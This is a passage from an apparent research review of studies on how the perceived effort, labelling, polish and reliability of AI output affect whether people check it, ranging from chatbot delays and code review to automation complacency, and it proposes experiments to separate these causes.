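A replay changes several things at once, so Chen and colleagues do not conclude that visitors marked the replays down for looking effortless. A replay makes the answer look as if less work went into it, but it also replaces text that readers can follow line by line with a block that they may skim. The block may also look like a stock answer not written for the request.

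Chen and colleagues found a penalty for answers that appeared at once and no reward for answers that streamed slowly. Both explanations predict this, so the slower streaming doesn't help to separate them. If visitors credit visible work, they should credit it equally whether it takes twenty seconds or forty, because they see the same work. If they find unfolding text easier to read, a pace below their reading speed makes it no easier.

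Chen and colleagues cite a laboratory experiment by Zhou and colleagues that independently supports the reading account. The experiment showed people the same texts at different speeds. Participants gave the highest quality ratings at a pace slightly faster than average reading, which was also the pace they found most comfortable.

The experiment by Tan and colleagues supports the effort account. The text appeared at the same speed after every pause, so ease of reading can hardly explain why the answers seemed more thoughtful after 9 seconds than after 2. But the difference was a third of a point on a seven-point scale, and it came from the wait before the text rather than from how the text appeared. The result suggests that people do infer something like effort from time, but it doesn't show what share of the much larger penalty on compar:IA comes from that inference.

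Chen and colleagues propose an experiment that could settle the question. Participants would all see the same answers, either at a readable pace or mostly in a final burst. Half would be told that software sets the pace regardless of how much work the model did. If this information shrinks the penalty while the text stays equally comfortable to read, people must have been inferring effort from the pace. If the penalty remains, reading comfort is the more likely explanation.

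If readers mark down an instant answer because it looks effortless, they might do the same with any AI draft they know took seconds, including one that arrives as a finished file. If they mark it down because reading it is awkward, the penalty doesn't depend on how they think it was produced, and we shouldn't expect it to affect a document they read at leisure.

### What people assume when they know an AI wrote it

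People judge effort from authorship as well as delay. They already believe that AI writes quickly, so telling them that an AI wrote something changes how long they think it took. Todasco and Cesare (2026), in *Know Your Author*, gave each participant one of two very short stories, both written by Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Some participants saw a human author's name above the story, some saw Claude's, and some saw no author. The table gives the results for the 254 participants who passed the attention checks. The times are geometric means, which limit the influence of a few huge guesses, and come from the 234 who gave a usable estimate.

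| Author shown | Estimated time to write the story | Average rating out of 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 148 minutes | 4.72 |
| None | 75 minutes | 4.37 |
| AI | 6 minutes | 4.52 |

The AI label cut the estimated writing time by a factor of about 23, to six minutes, but the ratings, which combined creativity, enjoyment, originality and willingness to recommend, did not differ reliably. Stories with no stated author had the lowest average rating. The sample was too small to detect a small penalty for the AI label, so there may still be one.

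Within each group, however, participants who thought the story had taken longer tended to enjoy it more. Among those who saw the AI label, the correlation was 0.37. The effort heuristic may explain this, but people who enjoyed the story may instead have concluded that it took longer. Kruger and colleagues avoided this problem by telling people how many hours the work took. Todasco and Cesare recommend that future studies of AI writing do the same.

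People may also judge the time an AI takes by a different standard. Six minutes is slow for a language model, though it would be careless for a novelist, so a participant who guessed ten may have thought the AI put in unusual effort. This would explain how estimated time could correlate with enjoyment within the AI group while the huge difference in estimated time between the groups had so little effect on enjoyment.

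A larger experiment did find a slight penalty for text labelled as AI-generated. In *The Effects of Perceived AI Use On Content Perceptions* (2024), 1,641 participants judged news articles, health posts, travel descriptions or jokes. People had written all the texts, but each participant saw one with a human author's name, one with a name and the words "with AI assistance", and one with an AI-generated label. On a five-point scale, the AI-generated label lowered perceived effort from 3.24 to 3.12 and satisfaction from 3.36 to 3.27. It had no significant effect on how original, well presented or trustworthy the texts seemed. Almost nobody mentioned the label when explaining their choice of text.

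The drop in perceived effort is far smaller than the drop in estimated minutes that Todasco and Cesare found. Some of the gap may come from the wording of the questions, because people can believe an AI is quick and still think a lot of work went into the text. Some participants assumed, for instance, that a person had supplied the idea and the AI had only written it up.

AI can even seem to make more effort than people do. In *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher*, participants judged an AI's empathetic replies to be more effortful than people's. The more effortful a participant found the AI's replies relative to the human ones, the higher they rated the AI's replies. A long, attentive reply probably looks like effort whether or not it took any time. The same could be true of a detailed contract summary, whose length and neat headings may make it look carefully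 prepared when it wasn't.

The evidence for a penalty is stronger for pictures. *Humans versus AI* (Bellaiche, Shahi and colleagues, 2023) examined why people prefer paintings labeled "human-created" to those labeled "AI-created". The label made less difference when viewers could see a story in the painting, especially to how much they liked it and how beautiful they found it. This suggests that viewers pay less attention to who made a painting when they find enough to respond to in the work itself.

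In *Human-made vs. AI-generated*, Lim, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested labels on short videos with 618 people who watch them. An AI-generated label lowered perceived effort, while a human-made label had no effect compared with no label. Viewers seem to assume a human maker unless they learn otherwise. Todasco and Cesare's participants may have done the same, since their time estimates for stories with no stated author were not significantly lower than for stories attributed to a human.

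A person who asks a chatbot for a contract summary knows that it took seconds, but a colleague who receives the summary by email, with no label, may assume that somebody spent an afternoon on it. If perceived effort affects checking, they may check the same summary differently. Labeling it as AI output could then change how the colleague checks it, but not how the first user does, who already knows where it came from.

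### From a low opinion to a check

In these experiments, people tend to think less of AI output that seems to have taken little effort, though the effect is uneven and often small. None of the studies measured whether anyone compared an output with a source, so they don't show that this lower opinion leads people to check more.

People can think poorly of an answer without doubting its accuracy. Tan and colleagues' participants found the fast answers less thoughtful but did not trust the information in them significantly less. The AI label in *The Effects of Perceived AI Use On Content Perceptions* lowered satisfaction but did not change perceived trustworthiness. A signer could likewise find an eight-second summary shallow and still assume that the notice period is right. Efendić and colleagues did find that time changed judgments of accuracy, but people doubted the slow algorithm.

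Visitors to compar:IA were more likely to call the same text incorrect when it appeared at once, which is the best evidence that instant output raises doubts about accuracy. They may have been giving a respectable reason for a choice they had already made. Or they may have checked the instant answers more closely and so found more of the errors, which were the same in both versions. The votes fit both explanations. Chen and colleagues suggest using answers whose accuracy the researchers already know, and asking readers how likely a specific claim is to be correct before they give any overall opinion. That would show whether delivery changes belief, though researchers would still have to log what readers looked up to see how much they checked.

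Tan and colleagues' software logged prompts and copying, but not visits to other sources. Participants also had little to look up, since a slogan or a reply to a friend can't be right or wrong in the way a notice period can. Twelve participants said the delay had changed how they worked, for example by making them send fewer prompts or double-check the output. Seven of the 12 were in the 20-second group, but the researchers asked only people who had noticed a delay, and far more people noticed the long one. Among those asked, about 11% in the 20-second group reported a change, compared with about 7% in the other two groups. This is at most weak evidence that slower answers get more checking, as the proportional-effort hypothesis predicts, because most of the changes may have had nothing to do with checking.

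People who think poorly of an output can also do something easier than checking whether it is right. Visitors to compar:IA could vote for the other answer, and Efendić and colleagues' participants could give the algorithm's prediction less weight. A signer with one summary and a deadline can only check it, do without it, or use it despite their low opinion of it.

Perceived effort may also affect how much attention people feel obliged to give a piece of work. Lim and colleagues found that viewers were more willing to like, save or share a video when they thought more effort had gone into it. They attribute this partly to reciprocity, the norm of giving something back for other people's work. If readers treat documents the same way, they could easily think little of a document that seems to have taken little effort and still check it only lightly.

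## Whether people put less effort into work that took little effort to make

Under the proportional-effort hypothesis, readers put little effort into work that took little effort to make. Psychologists and economists have described several tendencies that might explain why this would happen, though mostly in settings far from AI, such as shopping and assembling furniture.

### Reasons a quick draft might get a quick check

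Relative thinking is the tendency to judge an amount by comparing it with another amount instead of by its absolute size. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman gave the best-known example in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (1981). They asked people to imagine buying a jacket and a calculator for $140 in total and hearing that the calculator was $5 cheaper at another branch, 20 minutes' drive away. When the calculator cost $15, 68% said they would make the trip. When it cost $125 and the jacket $15, only 29% would. The drive and the saving were the same in both versions, but $5 seems larger compared with $15 than with $125.

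Someone signing a contract might likewise feel that twenty minutes is a long time to spend checking a summary that the AI wrote in eight seconds. This is an inference that assumes the signer compares the checking time with the time the AI took. They could instead compare it with the two hours they would need to write a summary themselves, in which case twenty minutes would seem short however fast the AI was.

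Economists' later formal models of relative thinking make the prediction less obvious. In *A Model of Relative Thinking* (2021), Benjamin Bushong, Matthew Rabin and Joshua Schwartzstein assume that people give less weight to a given difference in money or time when the available options span a wider range. Suppose the signer already has the summary and is deciding whether to spend twenty minutes checking it. Checking and not checking differ by twenty minutes whether the summary took eight seconds or an hour to produce, so production time should have no effect.

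The model predicts an effect if the signer decides before asking for the summary, when the options are to do without one, use one unchecked, or use one and check it. These take 0, 60 and 80 minutes with a slow tool and roughly 0, 0 and 20 with a fast one, so the range is four times as wide with the slow tool. If w is, say, one divided by the square root of the range, the same 20-minute check feels half as burdensome with the slow tool. But this applies only if the signer sits and waits. If the AI works for an hour while the signer is at lunch, the signer loses no time.

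*A Model of Focusing in Economic Choice* (Botond Kőszegi and Adam Szeidl, 2013) leads to the opposite prediction. It assumes that people give more weight to whatever the options differ on most. A long wait would then make the signer more conscious of time, so checking would feel like more of a burden afterward.

How meaningful people find a task could also affect how much effort they put into it. Nikolova, Milanova and Wang (2026), in *When AI Does the Work*, cite experiments in which people worked harder, sometimes for less pay, when they thought their work served a purpose. They argue that AI could make reviewing feel either more or less meaningful. A reviewer may feel that the AI has done the important part and left only the approval, or that the review matters more because no other person has looked at the work. A signer might therefore check an AI's summary less carefully than a lawyer's,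 or more carefully. The argument is about who did the earlier work, not how long it took, so applying it to production time requires a further inference.

*3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) builds a theory of code review from practitioners' discussions. Some practitioners link AI code to lower motivation to review, because no human author formed the intent behind it and there is nobody to ask. But in the theory, scepticism towards AI code also leads people to review it more deeply.

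People also become attached to things they have worked on. In *The IKEA Effect* (2012), Michael Norton, Daniel Mochon and Dan Ariely found that people who had assembled a plain storage box offered 63% more for it than people who had received one ready-made. This attachment depends on the user's effort, not the AI's. A signer who spent an hour refining prompts may be more reluctant to look for faults in the result than one who typed a single line. If so, people would check quick output more, contrary to the hypothesis. But attachment may also make people take more care to get something right, so its overall effect on checking is unclear.

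Other people's effort can discourage checking too. In *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, Khojah, de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026) interviewed programmers after a code review. One game developer said that strangely complex code from a person probably has a reason behind it, because the person "went through the effort of writing this", but that the same code from an AI would immediately look strange. If this attitude is common, people check work more when it took little effort to make.

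### Whether people try less after an AI label

In early 2025, Nikolova and colleagues tested whether people put less effort into a task when they think an AI did the earlier part of it. They surveyed nationally representative samples of 1,511 Americans and 2,117 people in the Netherlands. Respondents rated three slogans for a campaign encouraging people to drink more water. Everyone saw the same slogans, but about half read that AI marketing software had written them, and the rest read that a marketing professional had. At the end, the researchers invited respondents to suggest a slogan of their own if they had one, and counted a genuine suggestion as effort.

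About 26% of respondents suggested a slogan. The AI label lowered this share by 3.4 percentage points, or 13% of the average. The drop was about 4.4 points in the Dutch sample and a statistically insignificant 0.5 points in the American one. The gap between the countries could be due to chance, so it is not good evidence that Americans and the Dutch react differently.

The label also made the task seem slightly less meaningful, by less than a tenth of a point on a seven-point scale. Meaning fell by 0.07 standard deviations and effort by 0.08, so lost meaning could explain the whole fall in effort only if the decision to suggest a slogan depended almost entirely on meaning, which seems unlikely. Respondents may have thought that nobody needed another slogan from them when software could write as many as the campaign wanted.

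Either way, the task was to invent slogans rather than check them. People who see no point in adding to an AI's work may still be willing to look for mistakes in it, and these slogans had no right answer to check them against. The researchers recorded how long the whole survey took, but they used this to test whether their results were robust, not to measure scrutiny.

Abel and Johnson (2025), in *AI Bias for Creative Writing*, seem to have found that people put more effort into getting the rest of a story when it is labelled as AI-written. They gave 654 Americans the first part of a short story written by OpenAI's GPT-4 in the style of the author Jason Brown. Half were falsely told that Brown wrote it, and the others were told that ChatGPT did. Participants then said how much of a 50-cent bonus they would give up to read the ending, and how many minutes they would spend typing out a text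 to read it. The label made no significant difference to either offer. Participants who had offered at least a minute of typing then typed for one minute, and those who had seen the AI label typed 19.4% more words.

Both results can be right because the studies measured different things. Nikolova and colleagues asked everyone for a voluntary contribution of the same kind as the AI's work. Abel and Johnson measured how fast people typed in a job they had already agreed to do to read the story's ending. They used typing speed as a sign of whether readers were dissatisfied with the story, and it has little to do with how much care people take over AI output. The measure also leaves out anyone who refused to type, so the typists in the two groups may have differed in other ways, although the label barely changed average willingness to work.

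Abel and Johnson also recorded two measures that are closer to checking. When participants thought an AI had written the story, they spent about 2% less time on it, which could easily be chance, but the share who remembered which character had said a certain line was 6.6 percentage points lower. They may have read for almost as long but less attentively, like the students in Reichenbach and colleagues' spacecraft simulation who opened every reading without taking it in. The memory result comes from only one question about one detail of the story, and Abel and Johnson leave it for others to investigate, but it suggests that an experiment on checking should record what people notice as well as how long they look.

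### Whether reviewers look harder at AI-labelled work

Programmers routinely review each other's code before adding it to a project, so researchers can watch them check something that is either right or wrong. Khojah and colleagues asked 32 software practitioners to review four Python files while an eye tracker recorded where they looked. People had written all the code, and the researchers had planted faults in it. A header above some passages said a fictional AI tool had generated them and gave the prompt. Each of these passages had the header for some participants but not for others.

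Participants looked at the labelled passages for longer. The difference was negligible for short, simple passages but reached about 15 seconds, or 60%, for a 25-line passage. The label did not change how far their eyes jumped between points. Shorter jumps usually indicate closer reading, so Khojah and colleagues conclude that participants spent more time on the labelled code but did not read it more thoroughly.

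Some of the extra time may have come from the prompt, which only the labelled passages had. Fourteen participants used it in their review, and several looked back and forth to check whether the code matched it. They may have looked longer because they had something to compare the code with, rather than because they distrusted it. Khojah and colleagues did not score whether anyone found the planted faults, so we don't know whether the extra looking helped.

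*A Study on Developer Behaviors for Validating and Repairing LLM-Generated Code* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2024), an older and smaller experiment, gave 28 people, mostly students, three Java programs containing errors made by the coding assistant GitHub Copilot. Half of the participants knew that Copilot had written the code, and the rest were not told where it came from. The informed group fixed 57.7% of the bugs, compared with 44.6% for the other group. They also spent about 23% more time with their eyes fixed on the screen and reported putting in more effort.

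This is direct evidence that an AI label can lead people to catch more errors, but each group had only 14 people, and the difference was barely statistically significant. Participants could also use Copilot to make repairs, and the informed group seemed to use it more, so some of their advantage may have come from Copilot's help rather than closer checking.

In a much larger experiment, reported in *Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases Code Review*, Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues (2026) had 447 Microsoft engineers each review four pieces of code. A sentence in each description said whether AI had helped to generate the code. What the sentence said made no detectable difference to how engineers rated the code or its author, or to how many comments they left.

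The number of comments is a crude measure of scrutiny. Three of the four pieces contained planted bugs, but some engineers left no comments even on those, so partway through the study the researchers began requiring at least one. A reviewer who writes one important comment may also have read the code more carefully than one who writes five about style. It is also unclear how many engineers noticed the sentence about AI. Of the 238 reviews of AI-labelled code that included optional written feedback, 28 mentioned AI.

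Butler and colleagues also varied the author's job title. Engineers rated the same code lower when they thought a junior colleague had written it, but they left no more comments on it. So reviewers can think less of code without scrutinising it differently, at least as measured by the number of comments.

In surveys, reviewers say they approach AI code differently. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026) surveyed 239 reviewers, who ranked eight review activities by how much time each took. Running the code or trying it out ranked about one place higher for AI-written changes than for human ones, and writing feedback ranked almost one place lower. Running code is a real check, but a ranking only shows how people divide their reviewing time, so the total could have gone up or down. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) tested something closer to the hypothesis, using a questionnaire that mentioned low-effort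 AI contributions and differences in visible human effort, but it did not measure reviewers' time directly either.

The results for prose differ from those for code. In *Accepted with Minor Revisions*, Hazra, Majumder and colleagues (2025) paid 297 people, mostly with a computer science background, to edit abstracts of research papers. Some abstracts were the originals and others were written by OpenAI's GPT-4o. Editors could see the relevant excerpts from each paper and earned a bonus if reviewers accepted one of their abstracts, chosen at random. The table shows the average number of single-character changes between the abstract an editor received and the one they submitted.

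| Abstract | Editors not told the source | Editors told the source | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written by AI | 245 | 211 | −14% |
| Written by people | 310 | 248 | −20% |

Telling editors that an abstract was AI-written slightly reduced the changes they made, but that drop could be due to chance. Telling them an abstract was human-written produced a larger, statistically significant drop. If people mainly matched their effort to the author's, we would expect the AI label to reduce editing more than the human label, but it didn't. Hazra and colleagues think the human label made editors hold back for social reasons, which is similar to the game developer's benefit of the doubt.

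How much people edit is also a poor measure of how much they check. An editor can compare every sentence with the paper and change nothing, or rewrite half the abstract for style without noticing that a number is wrong. Among people told that an abstract was AI-written, those willing to use AI for their own writing edited less. They might have trusted AI more, or just liked how it writes.

### Why labels are a weak test

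These experiments give little evidence that people scrutinise work less when they know an AI made it. In two of the code experiments, people looked longer, and in one of those they also fixed more bugs. The large Microsoft experiment found no difference. People edited AI abstracts less, but the difference was not significant.

This counts against a strong version of the proportional-effort hypothesis. Todasco and Cesare found that an AI label can make people think a story took far less time to write. If people matched their checking closely to the time they thought an author had spent, such a label should sharply reduce scrutiny. But people may also infer from the label that the work contains different kinds of errors, or that nobody else has looked at it. A reviewer could think that a few minutes of work deserves only a brief look and still look longer out of suspicion.

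The label may also have changed perceived effort much less in these experiments than it did for stories. The Microsoft engineers read that AI had assisted a named colleague, who might still have spent hours on the code.

These participants also had little reason to skip the check. They had agreed to review, repair or edit, usually in a session of a set length. Twenty minutes of checking doesn't seem absurd to someone who has come to a laboratory for two hours to look for bugs. A sense of proportion would matter most when a signer with other work waiting has to decide whether to open the contract at all.

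None of these experiments varied how long the work seemed to have taken while keeping the author the same. The experiments on delayed and replayed chatbot answers varied time but did not measure checking. A direct test has to vary the time and measure how much people check.

### An experiment that could settle the question

Researchers could give every participant the same AI summary of a contract, with errors such as a missing renewal clause. Half would read that the AI had spent eight seconds on it and half that it had spent an hour. Everyone would receive the summary immediately, so that waiting time was the same for both groups. Participants could open the contract with one click, and each clause would stay hidden until they opened it, as in Reichenbach and colleagues' simulation.

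The hardest part is explaining why the AI took an hour. If participants hear that it ran on an old computer, they may not credit it with extra effort. If they hear that it reread the contract several times, they will probably expect fewer errors, and would then be right to check less. One solution is to say that it reread the contract but give everyone the same error rate from an earlier test, say 30% for both versions. At the end, participants would estimate the chance that their summary contained an error, which would show whether they believed the figure.

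Checking should also cost participants money, so they could earn 20 cents a minute on another task as soon as they finish with the summary. To vary the stakes, the researchers could take $2 from some participants' bonuses and $12 from others' for approving a summary that contains an error. These losses equal what participants would earn in 10 and 60 minutes on the other task.

Lijo's rule then gives a standard for how much checking is enough. Suppose a pilot study shows that finding an error takes 4 minutes on average, and participants only have to report it, not repair it. At the low stakes, the best choice is not to check, because the first minute of searching is expected to save less than a minute. At the high stakes, the best check of either summary lasts 4 × ln(0.3 × 60/4), or about 6 minutes.

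The main outcomes would be whether participants opened the contract, how long they spent on it, which clauses they opened, and whether they caught the errors. The proportional-effort hypothesis predicts less checking of the eight-second summary, even among people who think both versions are equally likely to be wrong. When the stakes were high, anyone who stopped well before 6 minutes would be underinvesting. People who checked the fast summary less but also thought it more accurate would be treating speed as a sign of competence, while those who checked it more would be treating low effort as a warning.

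A null result could mean that opposing tendencies cancelled out. To test this, the researchers could show the same materials to a separate group and ask how good the summary seemed and how long a reasonable person would spend checking it. A separate group would be better because asking the main participants beforehand might prompt them to check.

Two additions would connect the results to the work on labels and relative thinking. Some participants could read that a lawyer had written the summary, in either ten minutes or an hour, which would separate the effect of speed from the effect of authorship. Others could decide whether to check the slow version and then have to wait for it. Bushong and colleagues' model predicts that the wait would make the check feel less burdensome, while Kőszegi and Szeidl's model predicts that it would feel more burdensome.

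The experiment would need far more people than the eye-tracking studies had. If 50% of those who see the one-hour summary catch a particular error, and 40% of those who see the eight-second summary do, the researchers would need about 780 participants to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Finding out whether that difference is 10 percentage points larger at one level of stakes than at the other would take about 3,100.

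## Polished output, rare errors and habit as other causes of low checking

People might check an eight-second summary for as long as a one-hour one and still check both too little. Besides being fast, AI output is fluent, usually right and available at any hour. Each of these other traits could reduce checking, however much effort people think went into the output, and in ordinary use they all occur together. Someone who signs a contract after reading only the summary could be responding to the neat prose or to fifty earlier summaries that turned out fine, or could be acting out of habit.

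### Output that looks finished

Neatness is some evidence of care in human work, because a colleague who has tidied the headings and fixed the commas has probably reread the figures too. It is much weaker evidence in AI work, because a language model writes clean prose whether or not the content is right. Readers may rely on it anyway. In *Plausibility as Failure* (2025), people evaluating language models' answers relied heavily on length, formality and the number of citations.

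Polish could lead people to check AI output more or less. A summary with headings and numbered points looks like more work than a page of rough notes, so under the proportional-effort hypothesis people should check it for longer. But if they take polish as a sign that the content is right, they should check it less. To isolate the effect of polish, researchers could tell all participants that the AI took eight seconds, then give half of them a formatted document and the other half the same points as rough notes.

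Nobody seems to have run that experiment, but there are some data from real use. In February, Anthropic (2026), which makes Claude, published its *AI Fluency Index*, a study of 9,830 conversations from one week in January. A Claude model recorded which of 11 behaviours appeared in each conversation. In 1,209 of the conversations, Claude produced an "artifact", such as a document, some code or an interactive tool. Users gave more direction in these conversations, and were, for example, 14.7 percentage points more likely to clarify their goal and 13.4 points more likely to provide examples. But they were 5.2 points less likely to identify missing context, 3.7 points less likely to check facts, and 3.1 points less likely to question Claude's reasoning.

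Anthropic suggests that users may treat work as finished because it looks finished, but offers two other explanations. People may ask for artifacts when appearance or function matters more than precision, as with a screen layout rather than a legal analysis. Or they may check the work outside the chat, for example by running the code or showing the draft to a colleague.

Artifacts may also take more work to check than short answers. Fast production is a less likely explanation, because long outputs usually take longer to generate, so people who matched their checking to production time would have questioned artifacts more. Users were 9.7 percentage points more likely to refine the work over several messages when Claude produced an artifact, and across the whole sample, conversations with refinement were 5.6 times as likely to include questions about Claude's reasoning. However, Anthropic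 studied only conversations with several exchanges, so the index leaves out anyone who accepted the first draft without replying.

### Errors that rarely appear

Users have good reason to check an AI less when it is usually right, as Lijo's rule shows. A separate danger is that they keep checking but stop noticing errors.

*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) reported the first experimental evidence that automation complacency makes people miss failures. Forty people worked on a flight simulation for four half-hour sessions. They steered and managed fuel by hand while an automated system dealt with malfunctions, and they had to catch any that it missed. The system caught a constant share of malfunctions for some participants, while for others the share switched between high and low every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, people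 with the constant system were much worse at detecting its failures than the others. When monitoring was their only task, people detected failures very efficiently with either system.

An earlier report by the same group, *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992), gives more detail on a version with 24 people. The constant system caught 14 or 9 of the 16 malfunctions in each ten-minute block, depending on the group. People were not significantly better at catching failures with the worse system, although the groups were small. Detection therefore seems to have suffered because reliability never changed, rather than because failures were rare. Near the end, the researchers switched the automation off and left it off. People who had worked with the constant system improved but did not catch up with the others.

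A chatbot's reliability varies a lot from task to task, which might keep some users alert. But it could seem constant to someone who only asks for contract summaries. That person probably has other work waiting too, and Parasuraman and Manzey conclude in their review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) that complacency arises when other tasks compete for attention. It affects experts as well as novices, and simple practice does not cure it.

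People also miss more of what they are looking for when it is rare, even if they search every time. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues demonstrated this "low-prevalence effect" in 2005 by varying how often a target appeared in a visual search. When the share of searches with a target fell from 50% to 1%, people went from missing 7% of targets to missing 30%, as *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* recounts. According to *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, radiologists, airport screeners and drivers are all susceptible. Wolfe's group later tried seven remedies. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that only one, bursts of frequent targets with feedback, raised detection, and it also led to more false alarms.

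It can be sensible to miss a larger share of errors when they are rare. In Lijo's example, where a missed error means 600 minutes of lost time, the best check catches about 92% of errors when 10% of drafts are wrong but only 15% when 1% are wrong.

But some of these misses seem to be unintentional. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026), 60 people looked for a letter T among Ls on 1,420 screens. The T appeared on 10% of the screens for some participants and 50% for others. After a quarter of the screens, the researchers asked whether participants had just been thinking about something else. In most of the analyses, mind wandering accounted for most of the extra misses when the T was rare. People whose minds had wandered also took longer to decide that there was no T, so time spent on a check can be a misleading measure of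 care.

Rewards can help people find rare targets, but when rarity and reward conflicted in *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, rarity affected how people searched more than reward did. Finding a letter on a screen, as in these experiments, is very different from noticing an omitted clause, and few signers inspect hundreds of summaries in a row. Someone who approves AI-written code all day comes closer to those conditions.

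Research with newer AI tools suggests that people do respond to errors they see, though perhaps not enough. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026), 577 Americans watched an AI tool make one, three or five errors in ten diagrams. They then bid for the chance to use it, with a 50-cent reward if it drew the right diagram. The average bids were 27, 24 and 21 cents. At the same error rates, the chance to use the tool would be worth 45, 35 and 25 cents, so the bids fell by 6 cents while the value fell by 20. But participants had to write their own instructions for the tool, which may have led them to expect failure. Their bids also measure willingness to use the tool rather than to check it.

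In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) observed checking more directly. They gave each of 36 programmers six short tasks to do with a coding agent. The agent wrote correct code in two tasks and code that visibly failed an automatic test in two others. In the remaining two, its code passed the test but contained a hidden defect.

Participants fixed only 28 of 71 hidden defects. They nearly always did more than run the required test, but in about a third of cases the extra step was generic, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its own code. In 79% of the cases where they failed to fix a defect, they still rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5.

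Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 (9%) when one correct task came in between. Dissanayake and colleagues suggest that the failure made people more alert and a single success undid the effect. The second figure comes from only six people, though, and fading alertness may not fully explain the drop. The tasks came in two sets of three, and participants fixed 39% of the hidden defects that came before the visible failure in the same set. If the extra alertness had merely worn off, we would expect a rate closer to 39% than to 9%. The 39% is only a rough baseline, however, because by the second set participants had already seen a failure in the first.

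### How unchecked use keeps trust too high

People who trust an AI too much can correct their view only if they learn of its errors, many of which they find only by checking. Suppose again that 10% of drafts are wrong and an escaped error costs 600 minutes. According to Lijo's rule, a user who believes that 2% are wrong should check each draft for about 4 minutes. That is long enough to find 58% of the errors, so the user sees errors in nearly 6% of drafts and can tell that 2% was too low. A user who believes that 0.5% are wrong does not check at all. Unless the errors come to light in some other way, this user may count every draft with no apparent error as further evidence that the AI is reliable.

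*Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System* (Biswas, 2026) simulates 400 people who, at each step, do a task alone, accept an AI's answer, or check it. Those who check learn how good the answer was, while those who accept it unchecked get a weaker signal that makes the AI look better than it is. This lopsided feedback had only a modest effect by itself. When the AI was poor, simulated people who learned about it by checking ended with trust of 0.497 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.534 for those who didn't.

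In Biswas's simulation, checking collapsed when social influence made accepting answers unchecked more attractive as more of a user's contacts did it. With a poor AI and hard tasks, simulated users checked answers on 29% of tasks without this influence and on 0.2% at its strongest. At a medium level of influence, they checked on 4%, and making checking much easier raised this only to 12%. Letting them see that others were checking raised it to nearly 100%, if seeing this had a strong enough influence. These results follow from the simulation's assumptions, and Biswas offers them as hypotheses for experiments with real users.

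Feedback may have helped the programmers in the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues. After three tasks, they saw how their solutions had performed. They fixed 28% of the hidden defects before the feedback and 51% afterwards. They made extra checks about as often as before, but were much more likely to recognise the defect. Some of the improvement may have come from practice.

People can also lose feedback by letting an AI do part of the checking. In *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), people who saw a language model's explanations judged AI answers faster but were worse at detecting the AI's errors. The researchers suggest that people who accept more answers may conclude that the AI is accurate, trust it more, and examine its next answers less critically.

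### People who always check and people who never do

Chatbots are so easy to reach that someone can accept their answers dozens of times a day and eventually stop deciding each time whether to check. If checking depends on habit, or on a settled attitude to AI, it should vary a lot between people but only a little between outputs. A person who switched to a slower tool would keep checking about as much as before, at least for a while, whereas the proportional-effort hypothesis predicts that they would immediately check more.

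Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, found large differences in how often people checked a chatbot's answers. They gave 199 participants six factual questions, such as which South American country has the most plant species after Brazil, and showed them a chatbot's answer to each. Half of the answers were wrong. Participants could consult any other source, and a browser extension logged the pages they visited. Not counting visits to other AI tools, 82 people visited web pages for all six questions, 63 for none, and only 54 for some.

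Participants were no more likely to look elsewhere when the answer was wrong, which is not surprising because the researchers had made the right and wrong answers similar in structure. A friendlier tone made no detectable difference to checking either, although people agreed more often with the friendlier chatbot when it was wrong. People who trusted chatbots more were much less likely to visit ordinary web pages. But participants were more likely to visit them when they thought a question was hard for the chatbot, so their checking also depended on how likely they thought an error was, not just on their general trust in chatbots.

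The link with trust could run in either direction, because Yazan and colleagues measured trust after the questions. Low trust may have led people to check, or checking may have lowered their trust by giving them a chance to discover that the chatbot was often wrong. The feedback problem would predict the second explanation, since participants who never looked things up had no such chance.

Six similar questions in one sitting are also a weak test of habit. Every question carried the same small reward, so someone who decided at the start whether the reward justified a search had little reason to change their mind. Some people who seemed never to check may have used a separate browser window that the extension did not track. Participants who checked more, by visiting a larger number of ordinary web pages, were no more accurate, perhaps because the researchers had deliberately chosen questions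 on which sources conflict.

It is unclear whether heavy use of AI makes people check less. Yazan and colleagues found that frequent users trusted chatbots more, but did not report whether they checked less. Among the programmers, those with more experience of AI agents were neither better nor worse at fixing hidden defects. There is better evidence that attitudes matter. In an experiment described in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2,784 people worked with AI suggestions on an annotation task, and those with more favourable attitudes to AI were less likely to correct the wrong suggestions. People were also less likely to correct them when doing so took extra effort, so the effort of correcting an error may matter as well as the effort of finding it.

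### Telling the causes apart

Several of these causes develop over time, so testing participants on a single summary isn't enough to separate them. Researchers could give each participant twenty contract summaries in a row and randomly vary the stated production time, the formatting, how often errors appear, and whether participants later learn what they missed. The table shows the results to expect from each cause.

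| Cause of low checking | Pattern it predicts | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Little perceived effort | People check less when they believe the same summary took less time, even if it is the first one they see | No direct test; AI labels have not clearly lowered scrutiny |
| Polish | People check a formatted summary less than rough notes with the same content and stated production time | Anthropic found less questioning of artifacts, but the tasks differed and users may have checked elsewhere |
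| Complacency | Checking falls after a steady run of good summaries, especially when people have other work, and recovers after a visible error | Parasuraman and colleagues found worse detection with constant automation; the evidence from coding agents is thin |
| Wandering attention | People spend time on the check but miss more of the errors when errors are rare | Strong for visual search, where Dewis and colleagues link most of the effect to mind wandering; little evidence for documents |
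| Missing feedback | People who don't check keep trusting too much until they learn what they missed | The simulation by Biswas, plus better defect-fixing after feedback in the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, which may reflect practice |
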